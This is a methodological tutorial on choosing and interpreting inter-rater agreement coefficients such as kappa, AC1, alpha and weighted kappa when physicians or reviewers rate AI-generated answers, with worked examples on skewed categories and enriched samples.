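On a form with three levels, raters may use two and ignore the third. The unused level doesn't affect Cohen's kappa, because its share of the ratings is zero, but it does affect fixed-baseline kappa, which counts every category on the form. At 94% agreement, fixed-baseline kappa is 0.88 with two levels and 0.91 with three, even if nobody chooses the third. Hayes and Krippendorff criticise the coefficient for this reason. Whichever coefficient the team chooses, the pilot provides no evidence about whether raters would agree on when to use the unused level.

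### Two examples from 2026

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, asked two medical experts to check 272 criteria that AI models had written for scoring answers to medical questions. The experts separately judged whether each criterion was medically valid, clinically relevant, different from the others, and limited to a single requirement. The published pass rates and agreement figures imply these counts:

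| Property | Both pass | Both fail | Experts differ | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity | 269 | 1 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.496 |
| Clinical relevance | 243 | 10 | 19 | 93.0% | 0.475 |
| Non-redundancy | 247 | 6 | 19 | 93.0% | 0.357 |
| Single requirement | 222 | 23 | 27 | 90.1% | 0.573 |

The property with the lowest percent agreement has the highest kappa. Relevance and non-redundancy have the same percent agreement, but both experts failed ten criteria for relevance and only six for redundancy. For validity, kappa depends on the one criterion both experts failed. If both had passed it, agreement would still have been 99.3%, but kappa would have dropped from 0.496 to just below 0. The kappa for validity is therefore of little use, while the kappa for single requirements depends on 50 criteria that at least one expert failed.

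The second example involves a kappa-like coefficient near zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Skill*, used AI models to write questions about time series, such as hourly records of a server's load. Between six and ten reviewers then accepted or rejected each question. For 34 questions by GPT-5.4, pairs of reviewers agreed 91.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.011. Wang and colleagues blame the skew, citing a 97% share of "accept" ratings, and tell readers not to take the low alpha as low agreement. (The counts of paired ratings imply about 95.6%. The 97% figure is the share of questions that at least 80% of reviewers accepted.)

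Skew is only part of the explanation. Reviewers rejected about 4.4% of these questions overall. When one reviewer had rejected a question, another reviewer of the same question also rejected it in 6 of 95 cases (6.3%), so one reviewer's rejection was almost no help in predicting another's.

The reviewers agreed more on questions from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. These ratings were nearly as skewed, with about 6.8% rejections, but a second reviewer repeated a rejection in 30 of 118 cases, or 25%, and alpha was 0.246. If reviewers had repeated rejections that often for GPT-5.4's questions, kappa would have been about 0.22 despite the skew. The near-zero alpha for GPT-5.4 could mean that it wrote hardly any bad questions, so that most rejections were slips or matters of taste, or that the reviewers had different ideas of a bad question. In both cases, the individual rejections are a poor basis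 for deciding which questions to remove.

### A paradox or a lack of evidence

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low kappa*, described two results they considered paradoxical. In the first, a large imbalance between the categories makes kappa low despite high agreement, as in the mostly harmless set. In the second, kappa is higher when the raters differ in how often they use a category than when they use it equally often.

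The mostly harmless set can also show this second effect. Suppose only the second physician calls the 12 disputed answers harmful. The second physician then marks 14 answers harmful and the first marks only 2, so the two seem less alike than before. Agreement is still 94%, but Cohen's kappa rises slightly, from 0.219 to 0.237. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.219 because it pools both physicians' ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer alpha to Cohen's kappa partly for this reason. However, pooling doesn't fix the first paradox, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that a growing number of authors since 2013 have complained about such results from both kappa and alpha.

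Krippendorff replies that ratings without variation give no evidence that raters can tell the answers apart. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, alpha is 0 when observers cannot distinguish among the things they rate, or when they assign values at random. By this standard, a physician who ticks "harmless" on every form has shown no ability to recognise harm, even if a careful colleague agrees 96% of the time.

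*Do not force agreement* (2016), a response to Krippendorff, rejects the standard itself. It treats reliability coefficients as indicators of agreement between coders and calls Krippendorff's definition arbitrary. It also argues that easy tasks produce a lot of true agreement and hard tasks a lot of chance agreement. If the 186 harmless answers were plainly harmless, the physicians agreed because they had read them, and a baseline of 0.9232 far overstates how much of that agreement was due to chance.

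#### Trying both arguments on the table

Suppose each physician correctly judges 96.9% of harmful answers and 96.9% of harmless ones, and the two make their errors independently. If 100 of the 200 answers are truly harmful, the expected counts match those of the balanced set. If only 2 are truly harmful, the expected counts are almost exactly those of the mostly harmless set. The same physicians would therefore get a kappa of 0.88 on the first set and 0.22 on the second. This supports Feinstein and Cicchetti, because a reader who took 0.22 as a measure of the physicians' accuracy would be wrong.

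Now suppose that 32 of the 200 answers are truly harmful, and that each physician notices harm a quarter of the time but never raises a false alarm. Both notice the harm in 32 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 2 answers. Each notices it alone in 32 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 6, and both miss it in the other 18. Both therefore mark 168 + 18 = 186 answers harmless, including the 168 that truly are. The counts are again 186, 2, 6 and 6.

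The ratings of the mostly harmless set could therefore come from excellent physicians or from physicians who miss three quarters of the harm. The ratings do not contain enough evidence to decide between the two, which supports Krippendorff. Another coefficient cannot help, because any coefficient calculated from these four counts has the same value in both cases.

Kappa is also informative about the ratings, even if the physicians are excellent. With only 2 truly harmful answers, about 6 of the 8 that each physician marks harmful are false alarms. A team that used one physician's ratings to withdraw harmful answers would therefore mostly withdraw harmless ones. The 94% agreement is good evidence that most answers are harmless, but the kappa of 0.22 is a reason for caution about using a single physician's ratings to find the harmful ones.

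Zec and colleagues' data also show why a low kappa may deserve attention. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design, and about 84% of their ratings were "parallel", the most common design. Agreement was 0.719, kappa 0.230 and AC1 0.781. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 and consider it more plausible here because it is closer to percent agreement. But they also say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. If so, the low kappa reflected a real weakness, and a team that looked only at AC1 could easily have missed it.

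The same evaluators recorded whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042, but the confidence interval for kappa covered every possible value, from −1 to 1, so the result supports neither side of the dispute.

### A routine for the pilot

The following steps fit a pilot with two raters, and the team should repeat the calculations for each quality.

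1. Draw a random sample of answers from the same material as the main round. Have both raters work alone from the written instructions, and save their ratings before they talk. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that settling doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement.
2. Write out the full table of ratings before calculating any coefficient. Count the answers that at least one rater put in the rarest category. In the mostly harmless set there are 14.
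3. Calculate percent agreement, the baseline and kappa, then change one disagreement to agreement on the rare category and calculate again. In the mostly harmless set, this raises kappa from 0.22 to 0.32. In the balanced set, it raises kappa only from 0.88 to 0.89. If one answer makes a large difference, the sample has too few rare ratings for kappa to settle anything.
4. If kappa is stable but low, look for the fault in the definitions or the raters. A different coefficient would only make the fault harder to see.
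5. If kappa is unstable, or if nobody used one of the categories, add answers that are likely to belong in the rare category.

Reading the answers on which raters disagreed is often more useful than any of the coefficients. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters both assessed 20 of 89 AI models for satellite imagery before dividing the rest between them. They agreed on 93.0% of 244 paired ratings. Most of the disagreements concerned one boundary on a scale of how easy a model is to use, because one rater gave the higher level to any model with a software package list and a demonstration notebook, and the other did not always do so. They clarified the boundary before the main round. The 93.0% predates this change, so measuring how much the clarification helped would require a new set of double ratings.

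Young and colleagues also noticed that nearly all the models had the same rating on several attributes, so they reported AC1 alongside kappa. Yet kappa for all the yes-or-no attributes together was 0.92. Combining attributes that nearly every model has with others that almost none has creates plenty of variation, even if each attribute alone varies very little. Readers therefore can't judge from the pooled kappa whether kappa suits any single attribute.

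#### Adding answers from the rare category

Adding harmful answers can help distinguish between the two explanations for the ratings of the mostly harmless set. If the physicians rated 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, those who are right 96.9% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.88, while those who miss three quarters of the harmful answers would have a kappa of about 0.14.

The team first needs a quick way to find likely candidates, such as a search for answers that mention a drug or a dose. Suppose the search flags 10% of all answers, and the team draws 100 at random from the flagged answers and 100 from the others. The invented results below show how this sampling affects the estimate.

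| | 100 flagged answers | 100 other answers | All 200 as rated | Weighted to the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both physicians: harmless | 66 | 96 | 162 | 186 |
| Both physicians: harmful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the first: harmful | 12 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Only the second: harmful | 12 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 76% | 96% | 86% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

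The pilot now has 38 answers that at least one physician called harmful, up from 14, so the team has learned far more about the rare category from the same number of readings. Percent agreement has fallen from 94% to 86%, while kappa has risen from 0.22 to 0.34. Both changes happened because the team changed the mix of answers, not because the physicians rated differently.

The last column reweights the counts to match an ordinary sample of 200, in which the search would flag 20 answers and leave 180. Each of the 100 flagged answers therefore counts as 0.2 of an answer, and each of the others as 1.8. For example, the number of answers that both physicians call harmless is 66 × 0.2 + 96 × 1.8 = 186.

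Hayes and Krippendorff require the reliability sample to be random, or nearly so, and an enriched pilot meets that condition only after the analyst weights it. The kappa of 0.34 applies only to the mix of answers the team chose, and another mix could have given a different value. A report should include both the unweighted and weighted results and state how the team found the extra answers. It should also give the counts for the flagged answers separately, since they provide most of the evidence about harm.

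Weighting works only if the team draws at random within each group and knows how large the groups are. If the team writes harmful answers itself, they have no natural share to weight by, and the result applies only to that test. Invented answers also tend to be too obvious. Two physicians will both reject advice to take ten times the normal dose, but this does not show they would both notice when a pleasant reply recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. The additions should include borderline cases. They should be mixed in random order with the ordinary answers, and the raters should not know which ones the team added.

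## Choosing a coefficient for one-sided categories

In the mostly harmless set from the pilot, both physicians marked 186 of 200 answers harmless and 2 harmful. They disagreed on the other 12, with each physician marking 6 harmful. Kappa is 0.22, while other standard measures of the same ratings give 0.25, 0.88, 0.935 and 0.97. All are correct, but they measure different things, and some would be almost as high if the physicians had rated the answers without reading them.

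### Agreement on each category

Category-specific agreement is how often a second rater also uses a category, given that the first did. Each physician marked 192 answers harmless, and the other concurred on 186 of them, so agreement on "harmless" is 186 / 192 = 0.97. Each marked 8 answers harmful, and the other concurred on only 2, so agreement on "harmful" is 2 / 8 = 0.25. A more general formula covers raters whose totals differ:

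agreement on a category = 2 × (answers both put in it) / (first rater's total + second rater's total)

With more than two raters, the analyst counts every pair who rated the same answer. The 6.3% rate at which *TS-Skill* reviewers repeated one another's rejections is a pairwise figure.

Percent agreement is the average of the two category figures, weighted by how often the physicians used each category: 0.96 × 0.969 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.94. Because "harmful" has a weight of 4%, percent agreement would still have been 92% if the physicians had never agreed that an answer was harmful.

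Category-specific agreement is not corrected for chance. Two physicians who rated answers at random, but kept the same shares of "harmless" and "harmful" ratings, would agree on 96% of each other's "harmless" ratings and 4% of their "harmful" ones. The 0.97 is therefore barely above chance, whereas the 0.25 is about six times the chance level. The general formula for chance correction gives the same result for both figures: (0.969 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.22 and (0.25 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.22. With two categories, this calculation always yields Fleiss' kappa, which here equals Cohen's. Readers can calculate kappa from the two category figures but can't recover those figures from kappa alone.

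The measure is even more useful with three categories. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a handbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, describes two clinicians who sorted 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes. They agreed on 65% of patients, and kappa was 0.32. From the table of their diagnoses, agreement works out to 0.85 on derangement, the most common syndrome, 0.39 on postural syndrome and 0.21 on dysfunctional syndrome. That last figure is barely above the 0.19 expected if the clinicians had assigned syndromes at random in the same proportions. They had almost no shared idea of what dysfunctional syndrome was, and a reader couldn't tell this from the 65% or the kappa.

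Agreement on a rare category is hard to estimate precisely, however. If one physician marks 8 answers harmful and the other confirms 2, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmation rate is about 3% to 65%. Agreement also depends on the mix of answers. In the balanced set, where the physicians made just as many errors, agreement on "harmful" was 0.94. In the pilot enriched with flagged answers, it was 0.42 before weighting and 0.25 after, so an analyst has to weight this measure as carefully as kappa.

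### Two coefficients that stay high

Fixed-baseline kappa is 0.88 here, as it is for any two-category ratings with 94% agreement, however one-sided they are.

Gwet's AC1 does use the category shares, averaged over the two raters. With k categories, its baseline is:

AC1 baseline = sum over categories of share × (1 − share), divided by (k − 1)

For the mostly harmless set, the chance agreement used in AC1 is 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) = 0.935.

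Kappa's baseline for the same ratings was 0.9232, which is exactly 1 − 0.0768. With two categories, AC1 uses as its baseline the rate at which raters with those shares would *disagree* by chance. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares AI and human judgements of search results, describes AC1 in these terms and adopts it as the main measure. Counting disagreements shows how much this changes. There were 12, and every coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of these 12 to some larger number:

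| Coefficient | The 12 disagreements are compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 15.4, the disagreements expected by chance | 0.22 |
| Fixed-baseline kappa | 100, half of all the answers | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 184.6, the agreements expected by chance | 0.935 |

Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives formulas that make the opposition between kappa and AC1 plainer still. Take the share of answers both physicians call harmless, subtract the share both call harmful, and square the result: (0.93 − 0.01)² = 0.8464. When the raters' totals are equal, the formulas become:

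kappa = (fixed-baseline kappa − 0.8464) / (1 − 0.8464) = 0.22

AC1 = (fixed-baseline kappa + 0.8464) / (1 + 0.8464) = 0.935

If agreement stays at 94% while the ratings become more one-sided, kappa falls and AC1 rises, because kappa subtracts the squared imbalance and AC1 adds it.

### The reasoning behind AC1's baseline

Gwet assumes that raters have a reason for how they classify textbook cases and guess only on hard ones, so the correction for chance agreement should apply only to answers on which at least one rater guessed. Kappa's correction treats every rating as a possible guess, and Gwet attributes kappa's low values to this.

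Nobody can observe which answers were hard, so AgreeStat's chapter estimates their share from the ratings. The estimate is 1 when raters use all the categories equally often and 0 when they use only one. For two categories it is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of ratings in one category. For the mostly harmless set this gives 4 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.1536, or about 31 hard answers out of 200. Gwet then assumes that a rater who guesses picks each category equally often, so the physicians would match by chance on half of the hard answers, or about 15. Removing these leaves about 173 matches on 185 answers, which again gives 0.935. AC1 therefore estimates how often raters agree after the answers they matched on by luck are removed.

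The weak point is the estimate of how many answers were hard. Gwet reasons that if all the ratings fall in one category, "the raters must know what they are doing". Two careful physicians rating 200 harmless answers could produce that result, but so could two tired ones who had stopped reading. The estimate also looks wrong for the balanced set, where it implies that all 200 answers were hard. Physicians who guessed on every answer would have agreed on about 100, but these agreed on 188. An even split can come from guessing or from a set in which half the answers are harmful.

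The assumption that raters who guess choose evenly among the categories is just as important. Other statisticians had suggested that a rater in doubt chooses the usual category. Gwet replies that a rater who thinks one category more likely should choose it, and is then not rating at random. But Gwet also defines a random rating as one with no apparent connection to the characteristics of the thing rated. A physician who ticks "harmless" on a confusing answer because most answers are harmless fits that definition. Gwet's simulations support the formula, but they use AC1's own definition of true reliability, so they cannot settle whether raters guess evenly.

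Xie approves of AC1 rising when ratings are one-sided, arguing that high agreement between "two professionally qualified raters" should count as reliable. This argument depends on the raters being competent, which is part of what a reliability study is supposed to check.

### Two raters who ignore the answers

Suppose two raters label the answers without reading them, each choosing "harmless" at random 96% of the time and "harmful" the other 4%. They agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of answers. Kappa is 0, fixed-baseline kappa is 2 × 0.9232 − 1 = 0.85, and AC1 is (0.9232 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) = 0.92.

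The next table gives the values such raters can expect at other shares.

| Share marked "harmless" | Percent agreement | Kappa | Fixed-baseline kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 82% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 96% | 92% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 98% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Menzner and Leidner point out this property of both coefficients. They attribute it to the models behind the coefficients and don't conclude that kappa measures the one true reliability. Still, the practical effect is large. The physicians' AC1 of 0.935 is only 0.018 above the value for raters who read nothing. Once more than about 91% of ratings fall in one category, raters who choose at random in those proportions exceed an AC1 of 0.80.

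The main evidence that the physicians differ from the random raters is that both called the same two answers harmful. If each physician had picked 8 answers at random, they would have had two or more in common only about one time in thirty. The 12 disagreements are much weaker evidence, since random raters would have had about 15. AC1 is barely affected by the two shared harmful ratings. If both physicians had called those answers harmless instead, kappa would have dropped from 0.22 to −0.03, while AC1 would have risen from 0.935 to 0.936.

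AC1 remains stable when one category dominates, but much of that stability comes from giving little weight to the rare ratings, which are the unstable part of the data and often the part a safety team most wants to know about. This casts doubt on the common argument for choosing AC1 because it is stable. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on medical cases, uses AC1 for its physicians' ratings for this reason, and James also describes it as more stable.

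A single inattentive rater can raise AC1. If one physician marks all 200 answers harmless and the other marks 8 harmful, AC1 is 0.96, higher than for the pair who both used the harmful category. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used social media posts to track harms from AI, two annotators checked samples of an automated system's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator always gave the usual verdict. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and takes high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of consistently strong reliability. These figures are good evidence that the annotators rarely disagreed, but in those subsets the two never agreed that an output was wrong, so the ratings are no evidence that both could spot an error.

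Young and colleagues make a similar choice for two attributes of the satellite-imagery models. Their raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first attribute and on all 14 for the second, and the paper gives a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second kappa should be undefined. For the first attribute, AC1 is about 0.92, which Young and colleagues would regard as correctly reflecting high agreement. Reporting the raw count, 13 of 14, also reflects high agreement and lets readers see how few models the result is based on.

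Readers should therefore interpret a high AC1 much like a high percent agreement. To tell whether it reflects more than a shared habit of choosing the common category, they need to know what AC1 would be if raters assigned categories at random in the same proportions, and how well the actual raters agree on the rare category.

### Med-PaLM 2's choice of coefficient

The random-rater calculation also helps interpret one of the best-known evaluations of medical answers. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the preprint that introduced Google's Med-PaLM 2, three physicians independently rated each of 140 question-answer pairs on 12 questions about quality and safety. The preprint reports Randolph's kappa, another name for fixed-baseline kappa, on the grounds that it was more appropriate than measures such as Krippendorff's alpha "given the low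 baseline positive rate for several axes", for example incorrect comprehension. Agreement was "very good" (above 0.8) on ten questions and "good" (above 0.6) on the other two.

The preprint also lists how often Med-PaLM 2's answers received the best rating. If the triple-rated answers had the same shares, and each question had two levels, random raters would have scored as follows on five of the questions:

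| Quality | Share with the best rating | Fixed-baseline kappa for random raters |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of incorrect comprehension | 98.6% | 0.94 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 95.5% | 0.83 |
| No possible harm | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant information | 90.0% | 0.64 |
| No missing important content | 88.1% | 0.58 |

Random raters would have exceeded 0.8 on seven of the 12 questions and 0.6 on 11. Their scores would have been even higher with three levels per question. The physicians fell below 0.8 on two questions, those on missing content and unnecessary information. These questions also had the lowest shares of best ratings, a pattern that skew alone would produce.

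The physicians may still have rated carefully. Their exact coefficients may be well above these values, and the preprint correctly states that alpha would have been unstable. At a rate of 1.4%, about 6 of 420 ratings would have been for incorrect comprehension, which is too few to determine with any coefficient whether physicians recognise it. The low rate is a reason to collect more examples or to report the counts, not to switch to fixed-baseline kappa, which produces a high number without adding evidence.

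In the later journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) call the observed inter-rater reliability high but acknowledge that nobody had formally validated the rating form. They report harm more informatively in a smaller part of the same work. Eleven generalist physicians judged each answer to 20 questions from hospital specialists, and an answer counted as harmless only if at least 80% of the raters said so. By this rule, 16 of Med-PaLM 2's 20 answers were harmless, compared with 17 from generalists and 15 from specialists. These counts show how many answers more than a fifth of the raters did not judge harmless, which an overall coefficient would not show.

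### An experiment with known right answers

There is better evidence for AC1 and percent agreement than the stability argument. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested seven measures on a task where they knew the correct ratings. More than 300 people in Asia, Europe and North America judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers matched these judgements into 9,950 pairs and drew from these to build 384 artificial rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

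The sessions varied in the number of categories (two, four, six or eight), the split between the two main categories (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1), and the difference in length between the two longest bars. That difference ranged from one pixel, which made the task nearly impossible, to eight, which made it fairly easy.

Zhao and colleagues reasoned that people would guess only between the two longest bars, so two guessers should agree by luck on the right bar as often as on the wrong one. They therefore calculated chance agreement as twice the rate of agreement on the wrong bar. They subtracted this from percent agreement to get true reliability, which averaged 0.555 over all sessions.

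The second column of the table below gives the directional r-squared, which is the share of variation in true reliability that a measure accounts for, with a minus sign if the measure and true reliability move in opposite directions. The third column gives the average size of the measure's error in a session.

| Measure | Directional r-squared | Average error | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.130 | 0.685 |
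| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.093 | 0.600 |
| Fixed-baseline kappa | 0.69 | 0.096 | 0.556 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.324 | 0.240 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.323 | 0.241 |

Percent agreement, which all the other coefficients are meant to improve on, best predicted which sessions were more reliable, and AC1 came closest to the true reliability values. Kappa and alpha did worst on both measures, mainly because of skew. When the split between categories went from 50–50 to 99–1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability only moved from 0.55 to 0.56. Difficulty affected the raters far more than skew did. Their chance agreement rose from 2% on the easiest bars to 38% on the hardest, and no coefficient's estimate of chance agreement tracked that increase.

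These results are strong evidence that adequate raters can produce a kappa near zero. It is much less certain that they justify relying on percent agreement or AC1 for written answers, because the raters did not know and could not have guessed the split between categories, so they had no usual answer to fall back on. People who guess evenly between two bars behave as AC1's model assumes. Somebody who has read 50 harmless answers in a row has come to expect harmless ones, and two such raters who both miss a dangerous sentence will agree that the answer is harmless. Zhao and colleagues recognise that raters often have expectations about how common each category is and propose a further experiment on the effect. They also caution that visual judgements don't represent all tasks.

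The definition of true reliability favours some measures as well. Percent agreement is right agreements plus wrong ones, and true reliability works out as right agreements minus wrong ones. When wrong agreements are few, the two are nearly the same number, so a high correlation between them is no surprise. The coefficients, by contrast, divide by 1 minus the baseline, and the definition does not. Even a coefficient that knew the average chance agreement of 0.130 exactly would give (0.685 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.64 instead of 0.555. (The paper states that such a coefficient would come out too low, but its formula gives the opposite.)

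Applied to harmlessness ratings, the definition gives odd results. If 4% of answers are harmful and two physicians tick "harmless" on every form, they are both right on 96% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so their "true reliability" is 0.92. Zhao and colleagues derived the formula for raters who guess evenly, and do not claim that it holds for raters who tick the same box out of habit. The experiment included no habitual raters, although they are the main worry when nearly every answer is harmless.

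### AC1 and kappa as answers to different questions

Vach and Gerke (2023) object to treating AC1 as a corrected version of kappa. As Menzner and Leidner summarise their argument, replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, so AC1 is not a better estimate of the same quantity. Kappa is 0 whenever the two raters' verdicts are unrelated, whereas AC1 can then range from clearly negative, when the raters favour opposite verdicts, to nearly 1, when both strongly favour the same one.

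For the same reason, researchers should not apply kappa's verbal labels to AC1. In a widely used scheme by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". By these labels, the physicians in the mostly harmless set have fair agreement under kappa and almost perfect agreement under AC1. The two people who never opened the answers also have almost perfect agreement under AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values of the two coefficients cannot be compared and that the labels are inappropriate for AC1.

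*A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports to Norway's register of tonsil operations, used the same labels to interpret kappa and AC1, and relied on AC1 and percent agreement wherever kappa differed. Its claim that unbalanced categories do not affect AC1 is wrong. At 94% agreement, AC1 is 0.88 when the ratings are evenly split and 0.935 when 96% of them are "harmless".

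### A rule to fix before the main round

A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can choose how reliable its raters appear, and sometimes which group of raters appears more reliable. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated medical answers for bias. Fixed-baseline kappa was generally modest and Krippendorff's alpha generally poor. Physicians usually did at least as well as the other groups on kappa, and health equity experts usually did on alpha, so either group could have been presented as the more consistent one.

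The choice should follow from what the team will do with the ratings:

| Use of the ratings | Main measure | Reported beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The common verdict matters, as when estimating how many answers are harmless | Percent agreement and agreement on "harmless" | The same figures for random raters, and each rater's category shares |
| The rare verdict matters, as when deciding which answers to withdraw | Agreement on "harmful" | The number of "harmful" ratings behind it, and the value for random raters |
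| Both matter, as when the ratings will train an automatic grader | Agreement on each category, plus kappa | Percent agreement, and AC1 or fixed-baseline kappa as a second opinion |

In the first case, shared "harmless" ratings are useful information. Menzner and Leidner compare the raters to aircraft engineers, who should leave nearly every box on a defect checklist empty. An empty box is informative if the engineer looked for the defect. The team should therefore check that its raters read every answer, for example by mixing in a few harmful ones. AC1 is acceptable here if a journal or client insists on a coefficient, but the team should report its random-rater value next to it.

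The second case needs many more harmful answers than an ordinary sample contains. If one physician marks 80 answers harmful and the other confirms 20, the confirmation rate is again 25%, but the confidence interval narrows to roughly 16–36%. At a harm rate of 4%, collecting 80 such ratings takes about 2,000 ordinary answers, so most teams will have to enrich the sample and weight the result. The relevance judgements in *Query-Document Dense Vectors* are also an example of the second case. Relevant documents are scarce, and finding them is the purpose of a search engine, so AC1 is a doubtful choice as the main measure.

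When both verdicts matter, kappa is worth keeping if the pilot showed that its value doesn't depend on one or two answers. Moderate skew doesn't necessarily rule it out. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five AI models were correct. Only 13.6% of one model's answers were correct, but mean kappa was between 0.555 and 0.656 for all five models. Averaged over the models, percent agreement was 84.1%, fixed-baseline kappa 0.682, kappa 0.612 and alpha 0.598, so the choice among the three coefficients made little difference.

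The written plan should name the main agreement measure for each quality separately, since clarity ratings may be evenly split when harmlessness ratings are not. It should also state the lowest acceptable value for each measure and how many ratings in the rare category the team needs to draw conclusions about that category. If the main round produces fewer than that, the team reports the counts and collects more answers.

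## Measuring how far apart graded ratings are

On a scale from 1 to 5, two physicians who rate an answer 4 and 5 are much closer to agreement than two who rate it 1 and 5. Cohen's kappa and AC1 count both pairs equally as disagreements. Measures for graded ratings use the size of the gap, but they compare it with different quantities, so the same ratings can score very high on one measure and very low on another.

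Suppose three physicians, A, B and C, rate the clarity of ten answers, with 5 as the clearest. The scores are invented.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

B often matches A but sometimes misses in either direction. C always scores exactly one point above A.

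| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 0% |
| Within-one agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correlation | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Intraclass correlation, ignoring level | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, counting level | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.84 | 0.78 |

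Whether B or C agrees better with A depends on the row.

### Simple distances and correlation

Within-one agreement is the share of answers on which two scores are equal or one point apart. It is simple to understand, but high values are easy to get. Two people who pick evenly at random among five levels are within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% with three levels. If raters use only levels 4 and 5, within-one agreement is always 100%.

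The mean absolute difference is the average gap in points, ignoring its direction. A and B differ by a total of five points over ten answers, or 0.5 per answer. The result is in the scale's own units, so readers can judge whether the gap matters. However, it doesn't correct for chance, and half a point is a much larger gap on a three-level scale than on a ten-level one.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It does not detect one rater always scoring higher than another, so A and C correlate perfectly even though none of their scores match. This gap in scores matters if the team counts answers rated 4 or 5 as clear, because A then passes two of the ten answers and C passes five.

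### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, both in the observed agreement and in the chance baseline. Two sets of credits are common. With k levels, they are:

linear credit = 1 − gap / (k − 1)

quadratic credit = 1 − (gap / (k − 1))²

| Gap on a five-level scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Quadratic credit | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0 |

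Quadratic weighted kappa is simpler to calculate from the gaps between scores. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. To find the expected average, the analyst pairs each of A's ten scores with each of B's and averages the squared gaps over all 100 pairs. For A and B, the observed average is 0.7 and the expected average is 3.1, so kappa is 1 − 0.7 / 3.1 = 0.77. For A and C, the observed average is 1 and the expected average is also 3.1, so kappa is 1 − 1 / 3.1 = 0.68. Linear weighted kappa uses plain gaps instead of squared ones. The expected average is then 1.4 for both pairs of raters, so kappa is 1 − 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.64 for A and B and 1 − 1 / 1.4 = 0.29 for A and C.

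Quadratic credits penalize C's constant one-point gap much less than linear credits do. They also make rare large gaps count heavily. B's single two-point miss contributes four of the seven points in the sum of squares. In *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021) analyze an older data set in which two radiologists sorted 85 breast X-rays into four levels from normal to cancer. Kappa was 0.473 without partial credit, 0.568 with linear credit and 0.671 with quadratic credit. Tran and colleagues therefore warn against using one set of verbal labels for all versions of kappa. Readers cannot interpret a weighted kappa unless the report names the weights.

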